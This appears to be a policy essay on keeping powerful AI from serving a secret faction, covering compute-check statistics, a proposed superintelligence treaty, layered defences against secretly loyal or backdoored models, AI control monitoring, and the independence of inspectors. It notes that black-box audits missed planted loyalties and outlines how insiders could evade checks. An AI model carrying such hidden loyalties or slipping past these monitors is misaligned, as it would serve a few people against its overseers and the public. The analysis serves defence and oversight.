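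Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating. If 5% of a company's declared jobs were false and inspectors repeated 60 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only one job in a thousand was false, the chance would be about 6%. A company that secretly ignored a limit on research would have to falsify many records, whereas a faction might need to falsify only a few, because altering an existing model takes much less computing power than training a new one. The faction might not have to lie at all. If it accurately declared a job as "further training of the internal model", inspectors would confirm this without learning whom the changes served.

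Computing disclosures are better evidence of how fast a developer is progressing than of who controls it. To help show who is in control, they would have to name the person who ordered each computing job and the people allowed to use the result.

A treaty could make outside inspections of AI developers compulsory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored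 facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find hidden chips.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would make it very hard for a faction to train a powerful new model in secret. It would do less about existing powerful models, which people could keep using. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty could expose sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course does. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that runs the treaty. Other members would depend on those two governments not to grant themselves exceptions, and citizens of the two countries would need a way to find out if they had. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not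 yet exist.

### Checking for secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that black-box audits missed secret loyalties in tests, which is a good reason not to rely on questioning the finished model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends four layers of defence that begin much earlier.

The first layer protects the systems that developers use to build and run AI. Several people would have to approve any change to the training data or the release of a new model, and nobody could alter the logs. The developer would regularly compare the model in use with a digital fingerprint of the approved version, which would reveal a swap. This check is harder during training because the model changes constantly. Saving every intermediate version would solve that but take an enormous amount of storage.

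The second layer is to audit the training data. Developers would filter out suspicious material and record where all the data came from and who had changed it. Even a very accurate filter can let through enough bad data to affect a model, because training uses trillions of words and word fragments. The third layer is to examine the finished model by testing its behaviour and studying its internal workings.

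The fourth, called AI control, is a safeguard in case the other three have failed. Users would limit what the model could do on its own, watch it while it worked and block harmful actions. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using the models to check one another's work, which resembles Forethought's advice to armies.

Banerjee and Aarne count a company's executives among the possible attackers and note that executives may be able to influence internal reviews. A rule that two people must approve each change would stop a lone engineer, but a chief executive who appoints both approvers could bypass it, so at least one approver should answer to someone else. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four layers badly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will pay for the necessary work.

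They want the US government to help, partly by having its intelligence agencies test developers' defences. That makes sense against foreign spies, who are one of their main concerns. But it would be dangerous if the head of government were seeking control, because the agencies that knew most about the developers' weaknesses would work for him.

### Leaks, dependence and government influence

Companies worry that inspectors will take their secrets to competitors. An evaluator who works for several developers could do this by accident if it applied at one company what it had learned at another. Charnock and colleagues think the risk can probably be managed with ordinary precautions, such as accounts that expire, reading rooms on the company's premises and records of every file an inspector opens. Other industries have used similar methods for years.

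But these precautions also let a company watch its inspectors. During the summer trial at OpenAI, the evaluators used the company's devices and had escorts on site. An executive with something to hide could use records of what inspectors read to learn which files had interested them, and move the evidence. To prevent this, a third party could hold the records and open them only if somebody suspected a leak.

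Inspectors may also become too dependent on the companies they inspect. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a joint business group, and that some evaluators have signed an open letter against embedding firms with significant commercial ties of this kind. Refusing money only partly solves the problem, because even a self-funded non-profit needs the company to let it back in next year. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pool its funding, or that developers could pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

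A government could remove that dependence by making inspection compulsory and appointing the inspectors itself. It would then know what every developer's best model could do, and it could use the threat of endless investigations against companies that displeased it. Fist and colleagues say that new policies should avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. This concern is plausible, given that the White House decided in June which customers could buy two companies' models.

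Having several inspectors can reduce the risk that a plot to seize control goes unreported. If each has a 30% chance of missing a plot or keeping quiet about it, and three work independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3³, or about 3%. That figure is far too optimistic if the same company pays all three or the same minister can dismiss them. Extra inspectors also make leaks more likely. If each has a 5% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance that at least one of the three does so is about 14%.

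The inspectors should report to different bodies. One could answer to the company's board, another to a legislative committee that includes the opposition, and a third to a foreign regulator. European officials already give Americans a little of this protection, because a US president cannot dismiss them, though he could press an American company to keep them out. Each inspector would also need to be able to go to a court or the public if the body it usually reports to was part of the problem.

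Inspectors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Soon after the September pledges, OpenAI dismissed three staff for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Employees would be safer if the law protected anyone who gave information, even confidential information, to an approved inspector. Such a law would help less once automation had left developers with few employees.
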